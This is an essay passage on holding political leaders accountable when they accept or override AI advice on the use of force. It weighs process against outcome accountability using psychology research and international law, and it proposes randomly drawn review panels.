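Psychologists distinguish outcome accountability, in which people answer for their results, from process accountability, in which they answer for how they reached a decision. After a failed strike, process accountability would mean asking whether the leader considered alternatives, looked for contrary evidence and had good reasons for accepting or rejecting the AI's advice. A leader who could justify overriding the AI in this way would have less to fear from doing so.

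In their research review *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability* (1999), Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock found that accountability encourages careful, self-critical thinking only under certain conditions. People must know before they decide that they will have to explain themselves to an audience that is well informed and cares about both accuracy and how they reached the decision. They must also be unaware of the audience's views. People who know what the audience wants to hear tend to move towards that view, and those who learn of the audience only after committing themselves tend to defend what they have done.

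Political inquiries usually don't meet these conditions. The leader knows what the opposition thinks, and often learns of the inquiry only after the disaster. A law could instead guarantee a review of every decision to use force, by a panel drawn by lot after the decision from a list of qualified people. The leader could then prepare only by having reasons that would persuade a knowledgeable stranger.

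Judging people on their reasoning sometimes works less well than judging them on their results. In *Accountability and Adaptive Performance Under Uncertainty* (2017), Welton Chang, Tetlock and colleagues randomly assigned more than 1,000 people in a ten-month forecasting tournament to different kinds of accountability. Forecasters judged on their accuracy made better forecasts than those judged on their reasoning, and the gap grew over time. But those judged on their reasoning shared more useful knowledge with others. Forecasters judged on both were more accurate than those judged only on reasoning, and shared knowledge better than those judged only on accuracy.

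Forecasters in a tournament can learn from many results, but a leader may decide on war only once or twice, which is a reason to judge leaders mainly by their decision process. The AI system and the analysts who use it make far more predictions, so the government can judge them by their accuracy. A leader who followed the system's advice without asking for its record of accuracy would fail an obvious test of process.

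Process accountability could itself encourage deference if following the AI's advice became the approved procedure. In *Accountability Systems and Group Norms* (2017), Shefali Patil, Tetlock and Barbara Mellers warn that process accountability can encourage mindless conformity, while outcome accountability can encourage reckless departures from good practice. International law could create a similar problem. Ashley Deeks, a law professor and another contributor to the Australian project, argues that if an AI error leads a state to use force, that use of force will probably be unlawful unless the state's mistake was honest and objectively reasonable. If courts treated trust in a well-tested system as reasonable by itself, leaders would have a legal as well as a political excuse for deferring to it.

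People also find it hard to ignore how a decision turned out. In experiments that Jonathan Baron and John Hershey published in 1988, people rated the same medical decision as worse when it led to a bad result. A review panel might likewise decide that a leader asked too few questions mainly because the strike failed.

For small operations, some reviewers could read the evidence, the advice and the leader's reasons without knowing the result. Reviewers of a famous war would already know the result, but a government could still review its successes as strictly as its failures, and criticise a leader who ordered a successful raid after ignoring a serious doubt. Deeks recommends openness about reviews of AI errors, and suggests reviews of civilian casualties as a possible model. But reviewing only errors would miss leaders who didn't question the advice and succeeded by luck.
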